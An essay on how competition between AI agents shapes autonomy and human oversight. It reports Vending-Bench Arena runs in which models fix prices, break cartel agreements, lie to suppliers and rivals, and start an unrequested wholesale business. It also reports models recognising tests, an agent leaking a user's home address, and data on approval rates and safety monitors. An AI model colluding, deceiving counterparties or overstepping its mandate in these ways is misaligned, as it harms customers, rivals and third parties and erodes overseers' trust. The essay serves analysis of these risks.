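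Inc. Russia (2026) describes how the first cartel began and ended. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50. As soon as its rivals agreed, it cut its price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus 5 matched the $2.14 price. GPT-5.6 Sol then asked the management to fine or disqualify Opus 5, although GPT-5.6 Sol had broken the agreement first.

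The cut was profitable in the short run. If three machines share the sales equally at $2.15, each earns 65 cents on a third of the bottles. A machine that charges $2.14 earns 64 cents on nearly all of them, almost three times as much, until the others respond. Once everyone charges $2.14, each earns only a penny less per bottle than under the cartel's agreement, but each can again gain in the short run by undercutting the others.

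Over all the runs, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 suggested that each machine sell different products, and it offered a truce while privately planning to keep undercutting the others on its most profitable items. According to TechFeed, it ended one agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't mention this for a week, while both rivals were undercutting Kimi. It also started a wholesale business that nobody had asked for, and offered rivals discounts if they followed its retail prices.

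TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 identified price-fixing as something that might violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements. The model paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs.

Opus 5 broke agreements but still finished behind GPT-5.6 Sol. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Opus 5's better-known average of $11,182 comes from Andon Labs' single-player test, in which it had no rivals. Compared with single-player results, balances under competition were about 37% lower for Opus 5 and 23% lower for GPT-5.6 Sol, despite all the attempts to keep prices up.

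### Which models collude

Models differ a great deal, even when they come from the same developer.

| Model | Month of report, 2026 | Behavior toward rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Organised a cartel |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | Fixed prices, but less often than earlier models |
| GPT-5.5 | June | Never accepted an invitation to collude |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Started every cartel in five Arena runs |
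| Claude Opus 5 | July | Proposed or joined cartels in all six runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Proposed a price floor and undercut it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | Considered and rejected collusion about 30 times |
| GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | September | Did not collude |

Some of the cartels lasted. Opus 4.8 raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% after an agreement by email, and later noted that both partners had kept to it. When another machine charged less, Opus 4.8 threatened a price war that it said the rival couldn't afford.

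Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and that the share about coordination was more than twice as large. In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later considered it under the name "market stabilization". In a separate set of simulations, it formed cartels in nine of 12 runs, compared with four of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap that large would still appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 still finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena.

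Collusion had disappeared by Andon Labs' newest round, in September. GPT-6 Sol won three of four games and averaged $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. The three models' combined balance was 22% lower than when each ran a machine alone. That drop was no larger than the one Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had in July, so there is little sign that the July cartels protected anyone's profits. The comparison is rough, though, because the models and the number of games were different.

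The change between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 suggests that making agents more capable doesn't inevitably lead to collusion, and that a developer can train much of it away, at least in a setting like this one. But an agent that is honest with rivals may still deceive others. Opus 5.5 refused to join cartels but still lied to suppliers, and Grok 4.7 lied to both suppliers and rivals.

The simulation can show that models sometimes propose price-fixing unprompted and can carry it out by email, but not how often they would do so in a real business, because each model had only a handful of runs and the conditions encouraged ruthless behavior. Andon Labs' instructions to Claude Mythos Preview threatened to shut down the less profitable agents, according to a summary of Anthropic's system card for that model. The management ignored every complaint. When Opus 4.8 did turn down a cartel, it seemed to do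 so for fear of punishment, so an authority that imposed fines might have changed the results considerably.

Models also often realise they are being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered reading the paper about the benchmark, including how it models customers. Claude suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and placed only small orders. An agent may behave worse in a test than with real customers if it believes nobody can be hurt, or better if it thinks someone is grading its honesty. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson argues that people can tell a video game from real life, but that nobody has established that today's models can reliably do the same.

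The Arena also leaves out new competitors. The agents running three machines can agree on $3 for water because nobody can add a fourth machine. A cartel of web shops would have to bring each newcomer into the agreement or lose customers to it.

### When buyers have agents too

A price is only an opening offer if the buyer can haggle. Suppose the web shop would accept anything above $10 for a phone case and a buyer would pay up to $20. They could settle on any price in between, or

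10 + β × (20 − 10),

where β is the share of the $10 gap that the shop captures. With equally good bargainers, β might be a half and the price $15. If a better model raised β to 0.6, the shop would get $16. On 12 orders a day, that is worth $12, more than the whole $10 that the shop now spends on running costs. But buyers have the same reason to get a better model. If both sides upgrade, the price returns to $15, and both are left paying for the upgrade. This is much the same trap as in trading, except that the two sides of a sale fall into it instead of two rivals.

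Stronger models seem to get better deals. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), language models bargained as buyers and sellers over real products such as electronics and cars. The results differed significantly depending on which model represented each side, and some agents made mistakes such as exceeding their user's budget. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold 69 employees' belongings for real money, making 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect on prices. In parallel versions of the market, employees with a stronger Claude model got better prices than those with a weaker one, but they didn't seem to notice the difference. A buyer with a poor agent might therefore keep using it for years without realising they are overpaying.

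Skill at bargaining can include lying. In a single-player run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda when it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00. The new supplier matched the invented price, which was 26% lower than the real one. Suppliers who meet many such agents would presumably start asking for invoices, which honest agents would then have to provide too.

Agents make it worthwhile to haggle over sums that people ignore. Someone whose time is worth $40 an hour loses $10 overall by spending half an hour on the phone to save $10. An agent can make the same attempt for a few cents. In an early example from December 2022, a chatbot from the company DoNotPay negotiated $120 a year off an engineer's Comcast internet bill. Personal agents such as Muse could do this for every bill and cancel subscriptions that their users have forgotten.

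Many businesses rely on customers not bothering to haggle. Suppose a shop charges $20 and one customer in ten haggles the price down to $15, so the shop gets $19.50 on average. If every customer has an agent that haggles, the average falls to $15, and the shop must raise its list price, refuse to bargain or use its own agent to negotiate. A higher list price would hurt people without agents most, because only they would pay it.

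Shops can also refuse to deal with agents. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as a human visitor, while Perplexity argued that people should be free to choose who shops for them. Shopify, whose software runs online shops, added a notice to its merchants' sites in 2025 that forbids agents to complete a purchase without a final human review. Shops have fair reasons for such rules, including preventing fraud and mistaken orders. But Amazon also earns tens of billions of dollars a year from advertising, which an agent would bypass if it went straight to the cheapest suitable product.

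A shop that admits agents might instead charge them more. If it could work out from an agent's questions that the user would pay $20, it could raise β to 1 and take the whole gap. Agents would then have reason to hide that they are agents and how much they can spend, and shops would have reason to get better at detecting both. Small shops are in a weaker position than Amazon because they may need the customers that agents bring.

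Competition for buyers' agents could bring back the race for speed. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers built a simulated market in which customers' agents searched for businesses and dealt with the businesses' agents. All the models they tested strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. If buyers' agents keep this habit, a delay too short to bother a human customer could decide the sale. The habit looks like a fault that developers could fix, since an agent loses nothing by waiting a few seconds to compare offers.

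### Price wars, cartels and cycles

Omohundro expected rivalry to drive developers toward more autonomous software, but how strongly it does so depends on how prices change. In a price war, human help quickly becomes unaffordable. If the two web shops keep matching each other's cuts, a supervised shop, which costs $50 a day, starts to lose money when the price falls below about $13.88. An autonomous shop doesn't lose money until the price falls below about $10.65. An owner who expects a price war therefore has good reason to remove people beforehand.

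Collusion weakens that pressure. At $20 a case, a supervised shop still clears $30 a day, so its owner can afford to keep the human help. Removing it would add $40 a day, but the shop can now survive without doing so. However, high prices attract newcomers, and those with autonomous shops can profitably charge less than the cartel.

Markets can also swing between the two. Maskin and Tirole described such a pattern, called an Edgeworth cycle, in 1988. Rivals undercut each other in small steps until there is almost no profit left, then one raises its price sharply, the others follow, and the cutting starts again. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, found that Q-learning programs that take turns setting prices can fall into these cycles, with average prices above the competitive level. A supervised shop could survive such a cycle only if it saved enough while prices were high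 to get through the periods when they were low.

In all three cases, the owner has reason to stop approving individual prices. If a person spent two minutes checking each hourly change, the work would take 48 minutes and cost the shop $32 a day. A fixed rule can do that job without a language model, so price competition can remove people from this one decision while leaving them in charge of the rest of the business. An agent that writes its own emails to rivals is riskier to leave unsupervised, because it could commit its owner to an illegal agreement the owner has never read.

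## Why competition pushes toward autonomy, and what pushes back

An owner who stops approving an agent's prices or emails saves wages but lets more mistakes through. The web shop's figures so far have left out those mistakes. Suppose removing the supervisor saves the usual $40 a day, but the mistakes the supervisor would have caught do $60 of damage a day. The owner bears $15 of that damage in refunds and lost customers. The other $45 falls on outsiders, such as strangers who get the shop's spam or a designer whose drawings it copied onto phone cases.

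An owner who cares only about profit removes the person when

hw > E_own,

where hw is the pay saved and E_own is the extra damage that the owner bears. Removal leaves everyone together better off only when

hw > E_own + E_others.

| Per shop per day | Owner bears $15 of errors | Owner bears all $60 |
|---|---|---|
| Wages saved | $40 | $40 |
| Errors the owner pays for | $15 | $60 |
| Owner's gain from removing the person | $25 | −$20 |
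| Errors other people pay for | $45 | $0 |
| Gain to everyone together | −$20 | −$20 |

The last row counts the $40 as a saving for everyone, which assumes that the supervisor finds equally useful work elsewhere. Keeping the supervisor becomes cheaper for the owner once the owner bears more than two-thirds of the damage, or $40, so the owner doesn't have to bear all of it to make the better choice.

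This rule doesn't depend on rivals, and an owner without any would gain the same $25. But an owner with healthy profits can afford to give up $25 a day to avoid harming strangers, and competition takes that option away. If customers spend $60,000 a day in total, autonomous shops, which now cost $25 a day including losses from their own errors, can keep opening until there are 2,400. Supervised shops stop making a profit once there are 1,200 shops, so at 2,400 a careful owner loses $25 a day on each one and must either close it or remove the person. The 2,400 shops do $108,000 of damage a day to other people, more than their customers spend.

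If owners had to pay for all the damage, an autonomous shop would cost its owner $70 a day and stop being profitable at 857 copies. Supervised shops could keep opening until there were 1,200, and the autonomous ones would have to close. Competition therefore pushes toward autonomy only while autonomy is cheaper for the firms themselves.

### How much a human check is worth

The example assumes that the supervisor catches many mistakes, but people who approve an agent's actions one at a time may catch very few. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask permission by default before every command and file change. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them.

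The software company Hyrax reports a more informative test, in which Anthropic's human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic check blocked 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Claude Code's users seem to pay attention to bigger decisions, since they reject 39% of the plans it proposes.

If a web shop's unchecked mistakes would do $100 of damage a day, a supervisor who caught 13.6% of them would prevent $13.60 of damage for $40 in wages. Removing the supervisor would be better for everyone, even if the owner had to pay for all the damage. An automatic check that caught 89% would prevent far more, probably at a much lower cost. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and a program that recognises dangerous commands may be much worse at spotting an unfair refund.

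### Fewer approvals

The shop's owner probably doesn't write the agent, so the pressure has to reach the developer who does. Suppose two developers sell equally capable agents, but only one requires an hour of approvals a day. That developer can't make up for the approvals with a lower price. Even if it gave the agent away and covered the running costs, the owner would still pay a supervisor $40 a day, while the other agent would cost $25 a day, including the owner's share of its errors.

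Programmers have put this kind of pressure on developers. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer called Kai whose colleagues hated approving each step. His company thought skipping permissions entirely was too dangerous, so he began building a tool that would send only sensitive requests to a person. He dropped the project when Anthropic released auto mode, in which Claude decides what to allow and a separate safeguard checks actions before they run. He now runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. He still reviews work that affects other teams, where a mistake would waste his colleagues' time.

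OpenAI offers something similar for its programming agent, Codex. Its Auto-review feature has a second agent review requests that would otherwise go to the user. OpenAI says sessions then stop for human approval about 200 times less often. The second agent approves around 99% of the requests it reviews, even more than Claude Code's users approve.

Customers can also avoid approvals without switching developers. OpenAI found that frustrated users switched to a mode with no enforced limits, or gave permission for whole classes of commands. A sizable minority of its internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. A developer who requires constant approvals may therefore have less oversight than one who asks only about risky actions.

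Anthropic released a preview of auto mode on 24 March 2026 and opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August it became the default for individual and team subscribers. If the safeguard blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking a person for approval. Anthropic says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Some of that difference may be because the most productive programmers turned it on first.

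### How much autonomy people give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of the best data on how people supervise agents. It draws on Claude Code sessions and on nearly a million actions by agents that other companies built on Claude. A "turn" lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or a person interrupts it.

| Measure | Earlier, or newer users | Later, or experienced users |
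|---|---|---|
| Length of the longest turns (top 0.1%) | Under 25 minutes, late September 2025 | Over 45 minutes, early January 2026 |
| Sessions in which Claude needs no approvals | About 20%, users with under 50 sessions | Over 40%, users with 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5%, users with about 10 sessions | About 9%, more experienced users |
| Human interventions per session, Anthropic's own staff | 5.4, August 2025 | 3.3, December 2025 |

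The longest turns almost doubled in length, but the typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

Experienced users approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt more often, which suggests that many of them have changed how they supervise. Watching an agent in case it goes wrong still takes time. None of these figures measures h, which matters most for the cost of copying. Kai's three or four sessions are a closer guide, because they suggest how many agents one person can look after.

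Among agents built by other companies, about 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic thinks the true share may be lower, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes marked a person as involved when none was. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. These figures predate auto mode, and they may not apply to web shops, because almost half of the actions were in programming and no more than a few percent were in online retail.

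*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, looking at what the products allow rather than what people do with them. It uses the five-level scale on which the user of a level 4 agent mainly approves and the user of a level 5 agent only observes. The index's website puts chat agents at levels 1 to 3 and agents that operate a web browser at levels 4 and 5. Business agents are typically at level 1 or 2 during setup but often run at levels 3 to 5 afterwards, when an event such as an incoming email can start them without a person.

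The AI Agent Index also lists rising autonomy as a key finding, but its evidence that autonomy is rising is weaker than its evidence of how autonomous current agents are. The researchers substantially changed their criteria for including agents after the 2024 edition, and the new criteria required a fair degree of autonomy. The listed agents would therefore probably have been more autonomous even if the market had not changed. The researchers also relied on public documents and did not test the agents.

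### Muse and Dots

Personal agents are the clearest recent case of companies competing to sell autonomy. Meta released Muse on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI announced its Dots three weeks later. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* cites an estimate that Muse was downloaded 2.8 million times in its first two weeks. Both agents run on their own computers in the cloud and keep working when the user is away.

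The rivalry shows up most clearly in prices. Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* reports that Muse had a free version and paid plans at $20 and $100 a month, while Dots were available to individuals only from $100. On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to its $20 subscribers. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company attributed this to falling costs, saying GPT-6.2 Sol cost about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. Cheaper models made the lower price possible, but competition from Muse gave OpenAI a reason to offer it soon.

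Companies have competed much less to drop approval requirements. Forlini's *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (2026) reports that Dots need approval to permanently delete data, install software or make purchases, and that any research they do unprompted is read-only. Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something. Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse vs ChatGPT Dots* (2026) reports that such approvals are "quickly becoming table stakes" for personal agents.

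The rule for removing people helps explain this. The person who chooses a personal agent also bears most of the cost if it spends money badly, so they have a reason to want approvals, whereas a web shop's owner can leave strangers to bear much of the damage. Personal agents can still harm people in ways that approvals miss. For example, Muse once gave its user's home address to someone on Facebook Marketplace without permission and invited that person over, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026).

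### Pion and the claim that someone else would do it

In September 2026, Andon Labs released Pion, a research preview with a waiting list, for people who want to hand over a whole company to AI agents. The user sets a general direction, and an agent called Andonos divides the work among other agents, which can use email, a phone, a web browser and a bank account. Users can step in at any level but don't have to, according to iXBT. Andon runs its own shop, café, vending machines and radio stations on Pion and admits that they still lose money.

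Andon began by testing AI for dangerous abilities, and its founders worry about software that can gather money and power by itself. According to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, a French report that translates much of the company's announcement, the founders think companies run by well-behaved AI under human control could make goods much cheaper, but a badly behaved AI could use a company to build up money for its own goals. They want the public to know how close either possibility is.

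When the founders opened the San Francisco shop, they wrote that "this future is coming regardless" and that they would rather go first while monitoring every interaction (Observer, *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). According to blooloop, the same post predicted that humans "will not be able to stay in the loop".

The founders have good reason to think others would build such companies without them. Conway Research released Automaton seven months before Pion, and Polsia sells a similar service. The startup investor Y Combinator backs both Andon and a company called NanoCorp. Y Combinator's *NanoCorp* advertises companies that an agent creates from a single prompt and then runs "with no human intervention".

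One company's restraint matters less when more of its rivals are likely to act. If four other firms each have a 50% chance of launching a similar platform within a year, there is a 94% chance that at least one will, so Andon could prevent very little by holding back. If each has only a 10% chance, that falls to 34%, and Andon's decision matters a great deal. Given the number of existing rivals, Andon is probably closer to the first case.

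But that doesn't make the outcome inevitable. If five firms all launch because they expect the others to, each may be right that it could not have stopped the rest alone. The five together could still have prevented the launches, as could a law that applied to all of them. So although Andon's argument is a reasonable defense of one firm's decision, it is a poor basis for predicting what governments or groups of firms can do.

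Market pressure hasn't forced Andon to adopt autonomy either. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson expects companies with no human staff to undercut existing ones, according to Fortune (2026), but the money-losing businesses on Pion don't yet threaten shops with human managers. Andon moved early because of the competition it expects later, and it has a stake in that prediction. On its Y Combinator profile, Andon Labs promotes "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that people in the loop provide "a mirage".

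Going first has had some benefits. Andon says that Anthropic changed how it trained Claude Opus 4.8 after an earlier model colluded and deceived others in Vending-Bench Arena, and that deception fell considerably. But Andon discovered the problem in a simulation, and could have done so without opening a shop or offering Pion to the public.

### Competition or better models?

Agents would probably be gaining autonomy even if there were only one developer. A better model makes fewer mistakes, so E_own falls and removing the person becomes worthwhile sooner. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Improving one of these models can make many rival products more autonomous at about the same time, which would look like a race even if their makers were ignoring each other.

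Anthropic found that the longest Claude Code turns grew steadily, without jumping when a new model came out, so better models are probably not the whole explanation. Anthropic suggests that users were learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks, and that the product was improving. Competition may have driven some of those improvements, but the data can't show how much. The rise in automatic approval with experience doesn't require competition, since it occurred among users of a single product. Some of the rise may not reflect growing trust, because people who use an agent 750 times may have trusted it more from the start.

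The new default settings also suggest that the consequences of mistakes matter. Auto mode is now on by default for individuals and teams, but Anthropic's large corporate customers still have to turn it on. Both groups can use the same models, and the same competitors want their business. The corporate customers probably have more to lose from a bad command and more staff responsible for guarding against one.

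Some firms are replacing people for reasons that may have little to do with rivals' agents. *AI is the Strategy* (Bohnsack and de Wet, 2025) reports that Shopify told its managers to ask whether AI could do a job before hiring anyone for it. It also describes Swan AI, whose three founders want to reach $30 million in annual revenue without hiring anyone else. A firm with no competitors would also want to save those wages. Bohnsack and de Wet expect that firms run by agents will eventually compete at machine speed, which they call "synthetic competition", but they support this with one young startup and an imagined version of the airline Ryanair. Swan's sales agents still hand interested customers to a human salesperson.

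Competition has clearly influenced what agents cost and when companies launch them. There is less evidence that it has led companies to remove human checks, and most of that evidence comes from programming tools, where users disliked the checks and could easily turn them off.

### Customers who want a person

An owner may keep a supervisor because customers will pay for one. If the person brings in extra revenue of v dollars a day, removal pays only when

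hw > E_own + v.

In the web shop, v would have to be more than $25, or about 42% of the shop's revenue. Few people buying a phone case would pay that much more to know that somebody had checked the listing. People might pay it for a wedding dress or tax advice.

At Andon's San Francisco shop, a customer preferred dealing with a person. A reporter who wanted a soda had to order it by telephone from Luna, the shop's AI agent, while a human clerk stood nearby, and Luna thought he was asking for a lollipop. According to Slashdot, he wrote that buying it from the clerk would have been easier. The clerk told another publication that it was almost as if he were running the shop alongside an AI with a checklist. This was one customer's experience with one clumsy agent, so it isn't evidence of what most customers would pay to deal with a person.

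Using human workers can also make a service less attractive. TechSpot reports that Meta tried having human contractors handle some of Muse's calls, and one contractor made a racist remark. Meta ended the experiment after employees raised privacy concerns. People who let an agent read their email may not want a stranger to read it too.

### Making someone pay for the mistakes

Liability law can make a firm pay for harm that would otherwise fall on others. A draft US law, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The proposal is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

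The clause makes the developer pay, so it would affect the web shop's owner indirectly. A developer who had to pay the $45 might charge that much more to shops without a supervisor. Removing the supervisor would then cost the owner the full $60, so the owner would keep the supervisor. But if the developer charged every shop the same increase, the owner would pay it either way and still gain $25 by removing the supervisor. The developer would then have reason to build approvals into the agent or check how customers were using it.

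Liability works only if victims can find out who harmed them. Staufer and colleagues found that most agents don't reveal by default that they are AI, so people may not know what they dealt with, let alone who made it. If a fraction p of the outside damage leads to a successful claim against the owner, the owner's error costs are

15 + 45p.

These exceed the $40 in wages only if p is more than about 56%. If fewer victims succeed, the owner still profits from removing the person.

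Another difficulty is that a rare disaster can cost more than the owner has. Damage averaging $45 a day might come from a one in a thousand daily chance of a $45,000 loss. An owner with only $5,000 to lose would expect to pay just $5 a day for that risk. Added to the $15 of ordinary errors, this is still well below the wages saved. An owner with a thousand shops has more to lose, but could limit the loss by putting each shop in a separate company. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would charge each unsupervised shop at least $45 a day. A large developer can afford to pay for far more damage than the owner of a small shop, which is an argument for the American draft's approach.

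### Rules that require a person

Governments can also require human oversight directly. The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and step in. The high-risk category includes software that screens job applicants or helps decide whom to dismiss. The requirement would probably cover an agent that interviews applicants for shop jobs in Europe, as Luna did in San Francisco, but not one that only sells phone cases.

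The EU has postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The delay gives firms more time to prepare, but for at least another year a firm that pays for careful oversight may have to compete with firms that don't. A rule that applies to every firm removes that disadvantage, as automatic limits do in trading.

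Existing laws apply to businesses run by agents. Petersson told Fortune that Andon's café in Stockholm had passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. Andon also directly employs the San Francisco shop's staff, so it is responsible for them whatever Luna decides.

Anthropic argues that it is too early to require particular forms of oversight, such as human approval of every action, and that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but the test in which people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands supports its view. A law requiring the web shop to employ a supervisor that inattentive would cost it $40 a day and prevent little harm. Requiring a review of the agent's plans, or an automatic stop at a spending limit, might do more good with fewer hours of work.

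Online platforms can impose rules much faster than governments. Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site, saying the agent didn't identify itself properly. TechSpot reports that Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. A ban works even if nobody can measure or trace the damage agents do. But it affects careful agents as well as careless ones, and it leaves the decision to a company with its own interests.

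### Developers who held back

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than a day before announcing Dots, despite strong commercial reasons to release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised actions. Persistence is much of what makes an agent useful without supervision, so OpenAI gave up some extra autonomy because of the errors that came with it.

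This fits the rule for removing people. OpenAI would have borne some of the harm from a badly behaved model through lost trust, angry customers and regulators' attention. It also had other products to sell, and delaying one model did not slow its push into agents. Dots went ahead on the existing GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI launched the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol at the same event. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, about seven weeks later.

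Google kept releasing models. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was its fourth in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Google had no obvious reason to copy OpenAI's decision, which concerned a fault in one model. But Google's releases show how delays can lose customers, since those who didn't want to wait for OpenAI had something new to try.

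Anthropic's delay was broader. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, and this pause may lose it more customers than the training delay.

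Amodei had earlier urged other companies to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed with the need for caution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Dots AI agent*. OpenAI had already paused training its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, but it did so because a research model had gained limited internet access. Two days after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI made Dots available to its $20 subscribers. OpenAI had probably planned the release well in advance, so the release shows only that Amodei's announcement didn't stop it.

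A delay by one company may achieve little if others continue. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay would matter more if it persuaded other developers to wait too. As of 5 December, they had had less than a week to respond, and Anthropic plans to start training in January.
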